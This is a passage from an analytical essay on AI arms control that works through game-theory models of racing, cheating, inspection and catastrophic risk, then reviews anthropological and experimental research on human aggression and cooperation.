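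The treaty also does badly on the other three. It doesn't ignore the pursuit of security and power, since reputation is part of a state's interest, but it relies on reputation outweighing them where they are greatest. Its only answer to the ministries, armies and companies that would lose from it is the hope that public opinion will move. It does slightly better on misjudgement, because a government that sees its rivals join may become less afraid of them. By Glaser's test, though, this reassurance is weak, because an aggressor could sign while giving up almost nothing, so a signature is little evidence of a state's intentions.

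Mantilla's evidence shows that states sometimes accept rules for reasons that strict realists leave out, and those reasons could also help an agreement with good inspections. But the Geneva Conventions mostly regulate how governments fight and let them keep their armies, while Draper's treaty would have governments renounce war altogether. Draper acknowledges that even if they did, the treaty could not cope with non-state actors.

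## Mathematical models of rivalry, cheating and restraint

Keohane and Glaser argued in prose that selfish, suspicious states will sometimes cooperate. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show more exactly when. It is useful for testing the charge of naivety because the players in these games are assumed to be selfish, to cheat whenever they gain by it, and to have no authority above them, so goodwill can't explain any restraint they show.

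This section works through three small models before turning to published ones. The small models use illustrative numbers that nobody has measured. These models are useful for showing how much the answer changes when one number changes.

### Repeated dealings and the risk of getting caught

Suppose two governments choose in each period whether to hold back their AI programmes or race. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If one secretly races while the other holds back, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they play only once, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing earns 5 instead of 3 against a rival that holds back, and 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races. So both race, and each gets 1.

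But governments usually deal with each other more than once. Let d be the weight a government puts on the next period compared with this one, and p the chance per period that the other side detects cheating. Suppose that exposed cheating ends the deal for good. With d = 0.9, getting 3 in every period is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 today, and getting 1 in every period is worth 10. A government that cheats for one period gets 5 at once. After that it has either a dead agreement worth 10 or a live one worth 30:

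5 + 0.9 × [10p + 30(1 − p)] = 32 − 18p

This exceeds 30 only if p is below one in nine, or about 11%. By the same steps, restraint holds for other weights when d(1 + p) is at least 1. The required chance is low because cheating gains 2 units once, while a cheater who is exposed loses 2 units in every later period.

The result depends heavily on d. At d = 0.7 the chance of detection has to be 43%, and at d = 0.5 even certain detection is only just enough. A government's d may be low because it is impatient or because it believes the contest will soon be over. If it expects next year's models to decide the contest, it has little reason to care about the years after that. The 11% figure is therefore not very reassuring for people who think superintelligence is close.

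Dasdan (2026) gives the general condition for this kind of deal in *The Tragedy of Productivity* and has checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. Restraint holds if (1 − δ)G ≤ δψv for every player, where δ is the weight on the next period, ψ is the chance of detection, G is the one-off gain from cheating and v is how much more mutual restraint is worth than mutual racing. In the example, G and v are both 2, which gives the rule above. Dasdan also proves that no other arrangement based on public information can sustain full restraint when this condition fails, provided that a cheat can always secure at least the payoff from mutual racing. Sanctions from outside the game could still help by pushing the cheat's payoff below that level.

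The condition leaves out false alarms. If inspectors wrongly report a violation in 2% of periods and any report ends the deal, the agreement will last fifty periods on average even if nobody cheats. This makes the deal worth less to its members, so the chance that cheating triggers an alarm has to rise from 11% to about 15% to deter cheating. Negotiators would probably want suspensions and consultations before anyone ended the treaty, although milder penalties also deter less.

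### A breakout that nobody can undo

In the repeated game, the victim of cheating loses a round and retaliates in the next. Breakout is worse because the victim may never be able to retaliate. Suppose a successful breakout is worth B to a government, the penalty for being caught before it succeeds is P, and the chance of being caught in time is q. The government stays honest if the expected gain from breakout, (1 − q)B, is no more than the expected penalty, qP, so q must be at least B/(B + P).

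q has to be 50% if the prize and the punishment are equal, and 91% if the prize is ten times the punishment.

A breakout that takes months gives inspectors several chances to catch it. If they have a one in nine chance each month, the chance of catching it within twelve months is 1 − (8/9)^12, or about 76%. That deters a government if the prize is up to about three times the punishment, but not if it is ten times. Deterrence would then require a 91% chance of catching the breakout, which means a monthly chance of about 18% if the breakout takes twelve months and 55% if it takes three. Slowing a breakout down therefore raises the chance of catching it, just as better inspection does.

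The 76% figure assumes that each month's chance of detection is independent of earlier months, which may be wrong. If inspectors have no way of finding one secret project in five, their chance of success stays below 80% however long they look. P also depends on the other parties' willingness to impose it. If they will do so only half the time, deterring a government for which the prize and punishment are equal takes a 67% chance of detection. Under the Treaty of Versailles, P was close to zero, so detection did almost nothing to deter cheating.

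### Why governments refuse inspection

Closer inspection could make q high enough, but governments often won't allow it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain the refusal in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They ask why arms control deals are rare when arming is expensive for both sides and a deal that saves the money without changing the balance of power should suit everyone. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state can prove its innocence by letting inspectors in. They argue that inspections that reveal enough to check compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker.

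In their model one state may arm and the other watches. Arming costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ, and the watcher notices an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. A deal avoids the costs of arming and conflict, which leaves a surplus S to share. A state that the other watches only from outside will keep the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where G is how much better off it would be with the new weapons than under punishment. The left side is the reward it stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation. With illustrative values of δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 6 and k = 0.1, a 10% chance of successful arming per period calls for a detection chance of 16%. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, detection has to reach 43%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

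If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could raise τ as far as necessary and always reach a deal that left both better off, however tempting cheating was. In practice inspectors also learn where the air defences are weak. This adds a security requirement that openness stay below the level at which the watching state would do better to exploit what it has learned. A deal is possible only if checking compliance requires less openness than that.

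Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in three settings:

- **Iraq after 1991.** Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.
- **The great powers between the wars.** They limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but never limited aircraft or armies. British officials opposed inspections partly because these would have shown how run-down British stocks were, and so how little Britain's guarantee to France was worth.
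- **The Cold War.** A freeze on missile numbers failed in 1964, and a similar agreement succeeded later, once satellites could do the counting. Talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled while the United States asked for inspections anywhere at any time. They succeeded after it proposed inspecting a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

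The arms races in these settings make up almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. This means that the trade-off turned up in some very large races, not that it caused 40% of arming. Coe and Vaynman chose the races for their variety and did not sample them at random. The missile case is probably their best evidence, since the two sides stayed the same while the inspections changed. But Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in the meantime, and the Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than real secrets.

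The theory is discouraging for AI arms control. The harder it is to tell a military capability from a civilian one, the more intrusive inspections have to be. If one data centre serves both commercial customers and an intelligence agency, an inspector who checks the commercial work may see some of the intelligence work. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, and agreements to come more easily between two open societies than when one side is closed.

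The paper suggests some ways around this problem. A third party could inspect a state and report only whether it is complying, as long as both sides trust the inspector not to leak anything else. Better remote sensing can also reduce the need for on-site inspections. A footnote mentions a blunter solution, which is that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, so that inspectors didn't have to distinguish tractor factories from tank factories. Such a ban would have been easy to verify but very expensive. Similarly, a ban on all large AI training runs would simplify inspections but also restrict civilian uses.

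### When racing may destroy the winner too

In the models so far, AI is an ordinary prize. Many advocates of restraint think it could kill everyone, including the people who build it, a possibility that changes the payoffs in the game.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a government, losing it 0 and mutual restraint 4. If either government races, there is a chance c of a catastrophe worth −100 to both. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A government that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it can expect 10(1 − c) − 100c = 10 − 110c. This is more than the 4 it gets from mutual restraint only if c is below 6/110, or about 5.5%.

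If the rival is racing anyway, holding back yields −100c and joining in yields 5(1 − c) − 100c. Joining in is better by 5(1 − c), which is positive for any c below 100%. The −100c cancels out because holding back doesn't prevent the catastrophe, so a worse catastrophe would give a government no extra reason to hold back against a rival it is sure will race.

| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both race | Hold back while the rival races | Kind of game |
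|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.45 | 4.48 | −0.5 | Both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint |
| 3% | 6.7 | 1.85 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6% | 3.4 | −1.3 | −6 | Assurance game |
| 10% | −1 | −5.5 | −10 | Assurance game |
| 20% | −12 | −16 | −20 | Assurance game |

When the chance of catastrophe is above 5.5%, this is an assurance game, the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. What a government does depends on how confident it is that its rival will hold back. At a 6% chance of catastrophe, it should hold back only if it is at least 89% sure. The threshold falls to about 47% when the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and to 20% when the chance is 20%.

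*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, uses nearly the same game but sets the payoff for mutual restraint at zero. The risk of doom at which the changeover comes then depends only on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. That risk is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post uses this result to argue against the claim that nobody would agree to stop unless the risk were well above 50%.

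The post is also right that the changeover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose. But a government that fears losing more must be more confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and losing is worth −50 instead of 0, the confidence it needs rises from 47% to 84%. Dodge and Hochberg, who expect a Chinese victory to be terrible, could accept that the game is an assurance game and still want to race, because they are nowhere near 84% sure that Beijing would hold back.

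Much of the dispute about racing is about c, and the two governments may not agree on it. Suppose one puts it at 2% and the other at 20%. The first prefers to race whatever the other does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it can see that the first will race, so it races too. Dasdan gives a small example of the same thing, in which only one of two players is always better off defecting, but the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side gains by changing alone) is for both to defect. So it isn't enough for the more worried government to be right, and a negotiator would do better to try to persuade the less worried one.

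### Would governments that understood the danger still race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that c is close to 100%. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that leaders sometimes risk war but don't seek their own destruction, and that even North Korea, which broke international rules to get nuclear weapons, has not used them. They think people who expect some country to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance that everyone dies. They concede that a reckless state might take those odds.

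In the model above, racing alone is slightly better than restraint at a 5% risk, worth 4.5 against 4. The gap is small partly because of the payoffs, which are invented. At 95%, racing alone is worth −94.5, and a government should hold back if it sees even one chance in 400 that its rival will too. Leaders who shared Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate would therefore need very little trust in their rivals to hold back.

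The reply works only if leaders believe, before anyone builds a superintelligence, that it would probably kill them, whether their own engineers or a rival's built it. North Korea is a weak comparison here because everyone knows what happened to Hiroshima, while nobody has yet seen what a superintelligence does. Yudkowsky and Soares say the argument isn't that hard to follow, but many people who build AI systems understand it and still think the risk is far lower.

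For leaders who aren't persuaded, Yudkowsky and Soares fall back on the threat of force. They argue that even a sceptic would hesitate if the United States, China, Russia and several other powers made clear they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, and would use force if necessary. They cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. In the breakout model, such a threat raises P, and the holdout only has to believe that the others are serious. The threat works much better against a small country than against the United States or China, and one of those two may be the sceptic.

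### What counts as restraint in the race models

The best-known formal model of an AI race is "Racing to the Precipice" by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, published in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be, though care slows it down. The winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. Teams take less care when they dislike the thought of a rival winning, and adding competitors generally increases the danger. In this model, disaster is never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy, so a team that hates its rival enough has little to lose by risking disaster. Teams also cannot choose to stay out of the race.

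*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The basic version of the model assumes that exactly one of the countries is certain to build AGI, so the model is useful for thinking about pacing but almost useless for judging a ban.

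Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do set out to model a moratorium. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence. In their model a leading state and a lagging one each choose to race or pause, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. The parameter σ measures uncertainty about whether anyone can build the technology and how much capability it takes. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

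C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × L − 1

where s = 0.85 is the chance that a racing winner stays in control and L is the chance that the state would lose if both chose the same policy. For two equal states that see the race as winner-takes-all (W = 1), with σ = 0.1, this comes to about 1.6. A catastrophe has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, a companion formula makes pausing the better choice even against a rival that races. Between the two figures the states are in an assurance game.

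Greater uncertainty makes pausing easier. With σ = 0.2 the figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one state has a large lead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

The 8.9 figure conflicts with the table above, where racing is always the best reply to a racer, because a state that pauses in this model can still win. With equal states and σ = 0.1, a state that pauses while its rival races has an 18% chance of winning, and of doing so safely. If both pause, one of them still wins, with no risk. The moratorium Roussel and colleagues describe is therefore closer to very careful development. A government that really stopped would have no chance of averting disaster by winning, so the result probably applies more to pacing than to a ban.

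*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion from a winner-takes-all race in which all sides share the ruin. Raising the cost of ruin widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which rational players deploy a system even though doing so is bad for society as a whole, instead of deterring them. This may be because, as with the cancelling −100 in the small model, the size of the shared disaster no longer affects a player's choice once it expects the other to go ahead. The paper assumes two identical players and takes the pace of safety research as given. It proposes sharing the prize or making developers liable for damage.

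More competitors can make the incentives worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a critical number of competing firms above which firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. By contrast, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

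### Whether openness about progress helps

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams can become more dangerous when they know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. If that holds generally, the inspections and shared evaluations in many AI proposals could increase the danger. But each team in their model chooses once, so no team can respond to what a rival does.

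Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let rivals respond to each other's actions. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that each advance until they decide to stop for good. The leader's progress risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

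Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, either stopping immediately or racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, and faster detection doesn't always help. Firms lose less by waiting when detection is faster, so each may prefer to see the other stop first. The equilibrium in which both stop early can then disappear, though it returns when detection is faster still.

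Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms speed up, slow down and start again, which is closer to pacing. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and risk appears only when the best system gets ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a summary of how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety:

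- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing and race;
- between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work out an example at 0.9, where both firms would prefer to pace. A leader that slows down for a while as its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That difference of only 1.5% is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

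Fudenberg and Koh also consider progress that a firm hides until it releases a model. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. When the hazard is moderate, firms can keep pacing only if the delay is below some limit, so placing outside evaluators within the companies, as Amodei proposes, would make pacing easier to sustain. When the hazard is very low, no amount of transparency is enough, and when it is high, firms can pace without it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might carry over to the United States and China. The firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, and they might be more cautious if they also counted the harm to everybody else. Governments, though, may want things from AI that the model's profit function leaves out.

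### Which payoffs are true

Dasdan offers a general test for when rivals will fail to coordinate. It has five conditions:

1. several independent actors make their own decisions;
2. each can cooperate or defect, and defection harms the others;
3. defecting pays better whatever the others do;
4. everyone would prefer universal cooperation to universal defection;
5. obstacles such as weak monitoring or the lack of a central authority stand in the way of enforcement.

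The third and fourth conditions together guarantee that universal defection is the only equilibrium of a game played once. An earlier version of the theorem also counted the persistence of the failure over time as part of the result, but Dasdan corrected it to make persistence a hypothesis.

Dasdan argues that AI development fits the pattern if the payoffs are right, and gives it the highest score on a "Tragedy Index", above climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs. The scores are informed opinion, since they combine Dasdan's own ratings of how strongly each condition holds. The third condition is the doubtful one, because it holds in the catastrophe game only when c is below 5.5%, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the real value is that low. Dasdan also says that nobody has measured δ or ψ for AI, so even the condition for repeated dealings can't yet be used to predict whether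 a particular agreement would last.

No model can supply these numbers. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% from surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while median estimates for human extinction were around 5%. Those answers fall on both sides of the 5.5% threshold. They also concern advanced AI in general, whereas c is the danger that racing adds compared with restraint. That added danger is harder to estimate, and the surveys didn't cover it.

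The value of winning is just as uncertain. One reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that an ageing leader might place enormous value on winning, believing that superintelligence could save them from dying and let them live for a very long time. In the small model, raising the value of winning from 10 to 100 moves the line from 5.5% to 48%. The post's author replied that hardly anyone in government thinks about life extension when making such decisions. The reader had also pointed out that losing to a winner with similar values is less frightening, because most of the loser's values might survive, and the author agreed.

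The model simplifies the players as well. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state isn't a single person, and that an American president also has an election to win within four years. A president's d may depend more on the election calendar than on the country's future.

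## Research on human aggression and on behaviour in conflict games

The players in the models above race only when they gain from racing, and stop as soon as restraint serves them better. They don't fight out of anger, pride or hatred of foreigners. Critics who think arms control is naive about human nature believe that real people will sometimes fight even when it leaves them worse off. If so, a treaty could fail even if it left cheaters worse off. Anthropologists and biologists have tested this idea by counting killings, and experimenters by paying people to play games in which they can cooperate, cheat or attack.

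### Freud's pessimism and the Seville Statement

In 1932 an institute of the League of Nations invited Albert Einstein to discuss any problem with anyone he liked. He asked Sigmund Freud whether anything could free mankind from war. In their exchange of letters, *Why War?* (1932), Einstein blames rulers who want power and a small group who profit from selling arms. But he doubts they could lead whole populations into war unless man had within him "a lust for hatred and destruction".

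Freud also believed in a destructive instinct that nobody could remove, and hoped only to divert it by encouraging emotional ties and shared interests. He derived it from a "death instinct" in every living creature, an idea that has few defenders now.

Einstein and Freud both wanted states to hand their disputes to a central authority strong enough to enforce its decisions. Their low opinion of human beings led them to ask for a stronger institution than the League of Nations, whereas critics of arms control treat a similar opinion as a reason not to try. But Freud saw little prospect that states would give up the necessary power. He would probably have thought most AI proposals too weak, since they have to work without a world authority.

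A group of scholars who met in Seville in 1986 took nearly the opposite view. In *The Seville Statement*, which UNESCO later promoted, they rejected five claims as "scientifically incorrect":

- that people inherited a tendency to make war from their animal ancestors;
- that human nature is genetically programmed for violence;
- that evolution selected for aggression more than for other behaviour;
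- that humans have a "violent brain";
- that instinct, or any other single motive, causes war.

The Seville Statement on Violence concluded that "biology does not condemn humanity to war", which is modest and probably right, but the argument for it went further. It said that genes help to establish people's capacities without fixing the outcome, and then that violence is "neither in our evolutionary legacy nor in our genes", which is much harder to defend.

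Azar Gat, a historian of war, tries to separate the good parts of the statement from the bad in *Is War in Our Nature?* (2019). He argues that evolution equipped people for violent conflict, peaceful competition and cooperation, and that they choose whichever they think will serve them best. If he is right, changing the incentives should change how often people choose violence, as treaty designers hope.

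### Killing before there were states

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and more than 600 human populations, from the Palaeolithic to the present. They measured the share of deaths caused by members of the same species. Related species tend to have similar shares, so they could predict the human share from the mammal family tree. They predicted 2%, compared with an average of 0.3% across mammals. The share was higher in social and territorial species, and humans are both.

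Prehistoric bands and tribes were close to the predicted 2%. Chiefdoms were well above it and states below it, and the level fell sharply in modern times.

This result counts against the claim that violence is not part of our evolutionary legacy. It gives weaker support to the view that war is inevitable, because the 2% includes infanticide, executions and private murders. In comments that John Horgan published as *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, the anthropologist Brian Ferguson distinguishes the ability to kill from the inclination to kill, and murder from war. He also notes that 2% is far below the 15–25% that other writers often give for violent deaths in prehistory.

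Many of the higher figures come from the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley. In *War Before Civilization* (1996), he reports that the share of violent deaths at one prehistoric Californian village was at least four times that of the United States and Europe in the twentieth century. The psychologist Steven Pinker took much of his prehistoric data from Keeley, according to the newsletter report *Violence Before Agriculture*. Ferguson argues in *Pinker's List* (2013) that Pinker's list exaggerates how many people died in prehistoric wars.

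*Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (Fry and Söderberg, 2013) examines who killed whom, and why, in 21 societies of mobile foragers, who live in small bands and move camp often. The societies come from a standard anthropological sample, and the early accounts of them describe 148 lethal incidents. Of the 135 with clear information, 55% involved one killer and one victim. Motives were mostly personal, such as two men competing for a woman or a family taking revenge. In ten of the societies, nobody recorded a case of two or more people killing together. The Tiwi of Australia accounted for 69 of the incidents, and for 38 of the 50 that arose from disputes between groups.

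The economist Samuel Bowles soon replied with *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013), which makes several objections to the sample. It leaves out settled foragers, some of whom fought a great deal. All 21 societies lived under states that tried to suppress raiding. They also lived in a stable climate, whereas sharp climate swings pushed earlier foragers into strangers' territory. The data also omit attacks in the Andaman Islands that a famous ethnography describes. Bowles estimates that fighting between groups caused about 14% of all deaths in the foraging populations he could measure.

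Fry and Söderberg's finding and Bowles's estimate are compatible, since a society could have many murders and still lose a large share of its people in raids. Bowles's 14% is harder to reconcile with the 2% that Gómez and colleagues found for all kinds of killing combined in prehistoric bands and tribes. Gómez and colleagues studied many more populations and gave more weight to larger samples, which is a reason to prefer their figure for the typical case. Wounds to soft tissue may not show on a skeleton, but Gómez and colleagues found no sign of a resulting undercount in periods for which they also had written statistics.

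The argument continued in 2025, when Glowacki responded to a new paper by Fry in *Robust evidence that mobile hunter-gatherers participated in war*. The cross-cultural study *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (2025) also reports that war occurs among mobile foragers, though its scale and frequency vary. *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence* (2024) describes injured skeletons at Jebel Sahaba in Sudan that are at least 13,400 years old.

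Some of the disagreement is about what counts as war. In an earlier paper, *Myths About the Evolution of War*, Luke Glowacki defines war as lethal violence by a coalition against members of another group, whatever the motive. On that definition a revenge raid is war, while Fry and Söderberg might call it a feud. Glowacki thinks people almost certainly inherited capacities for both small-scale war and friendship across groups. In *The evolution of peace* (2022) he adds that humans are the only species with lasting, mutually useful relationships between unrelated groups. Small-scale war is probably much older than states, but nobody knows how common it was.

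### Angry violence and planned violence

The British primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that people who ask whether humans are peaceful or violent confuse different behaviours. He distinguishes reactive aggression, an angry response to a threat or provocation, from proactive aggression, a planned attack for some purpose. In "Two Types of Aggression in Human Evolution" (2018), he argues that people show very little reactive aggression and a great deal of proactive aggression compared with chimpanzees.

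Recent work on primates also suggests that aggression isn't a single trait. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, compared 100 kinds of primate, including humans. Those in which adults kill adults of other groups are also more likely to have killings within a group (a correlation of about 0.5). Everyday aggression, such as chasing and hitting, was only weakly related to killing. These estimates are rough. The correlation between everyday aggression within groups and killing between groups was 0.13, but it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.50 to 0.67. Even so, the data don't support the idea that a quarrelsome species must be warlike.

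Planned violence is the part of the charge that matters most for AI agreements. Chimpanzees that raid their neighbours usually attack when they heavily outnumber the victim, so they run little risk. A breakout is attractive for the same reason, since the government attempting it expects to gain an advantage before anyone can hit back. But people who plan also weigh the consequences, so detection and penalties can deter them when they would not deter someone in a rage. Planned attackers behave much like the calculating cheats in game-theory models, and a proposal designed on the assumption that governments will cheat whenever they expect to gain already accounts for them.

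### Whether war is declining

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that almost every kind of violence has declined over the long run. He attributed the decline partly to states, trade and the spread of reason. It would be risky for advocates of AI agreements to rely on this trend.

The trend depends on the disputed prehistoric death rates above and, for the modern period, largely on the absence of a world war since 1945. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb challenged the modern evidence in "On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts" (2016). A few enormous wars cause a large share of all war deaths, so the average over a quiet period can be far below the true risk. Cirillo and Taleb used estimates for the past two thousand years and found no trend in the time between very large wars.

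If wars on the scale of the world wars break out at random about once a century, the chance of having none in the 81 years since 1945 is e^(−0.81), or about 44%, even if nobody has become more peaceful. Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative calm since the Second World War would have to last another century or more before statisticians could confidently distinguish it from luck.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no steady decline in how readily states start conflicts, although their readiness did fall after the Cold War. He found no decline in how deadly conflicts become. He also argued that states within the same international order, such as the Concert of Europe after 1815, fought each other less.

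Pinker has replied that he described a decline without promising that it would continue. That is fair, but it means advocates can't count on the decline continuing, and cautious advocates should assume that the danger of a great war is about what it always was. A steady rate of war worldwide doesn't help critics much either, because it doesn't show whether two particular governments can keep a particular agreement.

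### What a constant human nature cannot explain

Even if Einstein and Freud were right that humans have an instinct for aggression, that would not mean AI agreements must fail. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and now share a currency. Their people did not change biologically over that time, so, as Waltz argued, human nature alone cannot explain the shift from war to peace.

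A critic can answer that a constant human tendency to aggression may still limit what agreements can achieve. No large society has eliminated murder, and perhaps no set of rival states can sustain an agreement that requires too much trust. This is a reasonable argument against plans like Draper's treaty, which relies on governments coming to want peace. It is weaker against a plan under which governments refrain from one expensive industrial activity and others can check that they do.

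Modern war also requires much more than anger. The Seville scholars observed that its institutions use people's obedience and idealism, along with planning and calculation. In Bowles's models of evolution, groups with more people willing to make sacrifices for one another tend to win conflicts, so war may have favoured loyalty. Leaders who want a war or an arms race can appeal to that loyalty without making anyone more aggressive.

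Not all war requires institutions. The 2025 cross-cultural study describes raids and ambushes by volunteers in societies with no formal army. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* (2023) reports injuries from axes and projectiles that suggest planned killing, probably between groups. But for now, only a large organisation with data centres, engineers and a great deal of money can build a frontier AI model, so an agreement has to restrain a small number of institutions.

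The charge about human aggression would become much stronger if better algorithms let small groups build very dangerous systems, as Miotti fears. An agreement would then have to restrain an enormous number of people, and a wish to destroy would matter even if few of them had it.

Fry and Söderberg (2014), in *Myths about hunter-gatherers redux*, write that the dispute over foragers has implications for foreign policy. The dispute may well influence how hopeful politicians feel, but a negotiator could not use a death rate among foragers, whether 2% or 14%, to decide how many inspectors to ask for.

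### Cooperation and forgiveness in repeated games

Laboratory games are closer to the choice that governments face. In a typical experiment, students play a prisoner's dilemma for money with an anonymous partner. After each round a computer ends the match with a fixed probability, so the chance of another round serves as d, the weight on the future.

Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette reviewed this research in "On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games" (2018), pooling the choices of more than 2,000 subjects. People cooperate more when another round is more likely, but they often fail to cooperate even when the theory allows it. Cooperation becomes common mainly when it also offers a good expected payoff to someone unsure what their partner will do.

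An experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette published in 2011 shows how much the reward for mutual cooperation can affect behaviour. Players earned 25 points each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other 12. After each round, there was a three in four chance of another. Experienced players cooperated only about a fifth of the time when mutual cooperation earned them 32 points each, but about three quarters of the time when it earned them 48. Selfish players could have sustained full cooperation in both cases.

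The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which mutual restraint gives each side 3, mutual racing gives each side 1, and racing alone gives the racer 5 and its rival 0. Suppose each government can see cheating at once and must choose between racing forever and holding back until the other cheats. If d is 0.5, it should hold back only if it is certain that its rival will do the same. At 0.6 it needs to be 50% confident, and at 0.9 only about 6%. An agreement that barely meets the mathematical condition for stability is therefore likely to fail in practice, so negotiators need to exceed that condition by a wide margin.

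In the main treatments of "Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive" (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber simulated mistakes by having a computer reverse a player's choice one time in eight. The partner saw the result but not the intention. Players still cooperated a good deal when the rewards were high enough. The successful strategies usually tolerated a first defection, and many players went back to cooperating after punishing their partner.

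This result is encouraging for agreements in which inspectors sometimes raise false alarms. Many players adopted, on their own, something like the consultations and temporary suspensions that a sensible treaty might include. Leniency is more dangerous where a single violation could be decisive, so the experiment is better evidence for forgiving a late report or an ambiguous reading from a data centre than for forgiving a secret training run.

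### Attacking out of fear and racing for the sake of winning

A player who defects in a prisoner's dilemma may be greedy, frightened or spiteful, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi designed a two-player game to isolate fear in "Preemptive Strike" (2013). Pressing a button cost the attacker a little money, cost the other player much more, and prevented the other player from attacking. Someone who cared only about money had no reason to press it except to avoid an attack. Players attacked far more often when both had a button than when only one did.

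Most of the players who faced no threat did not attack, although it was safe to. If people simply enjoyed hurting others, these players should have attacked. The result fits the security dilemma better than a theory of innate aggression, and it suggests that reassurance can prevent some attacks.

Contests, the nearest laboratory equivalent of a technology race, give the critics better evidence. Each player spends money to improve the chance of winning a prize, and the loser gets nothing back. In one common version, a player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. With two players and a prize of 100, selfish and well-informed players would spend 25 each. Roman Sheremeta reviewed thirty such experiments in 2013 and found that the median overspending, relative to the theoretical prediction, was 72%. In this example, that would mean 43 each, or 86 in total for a prize of 100.

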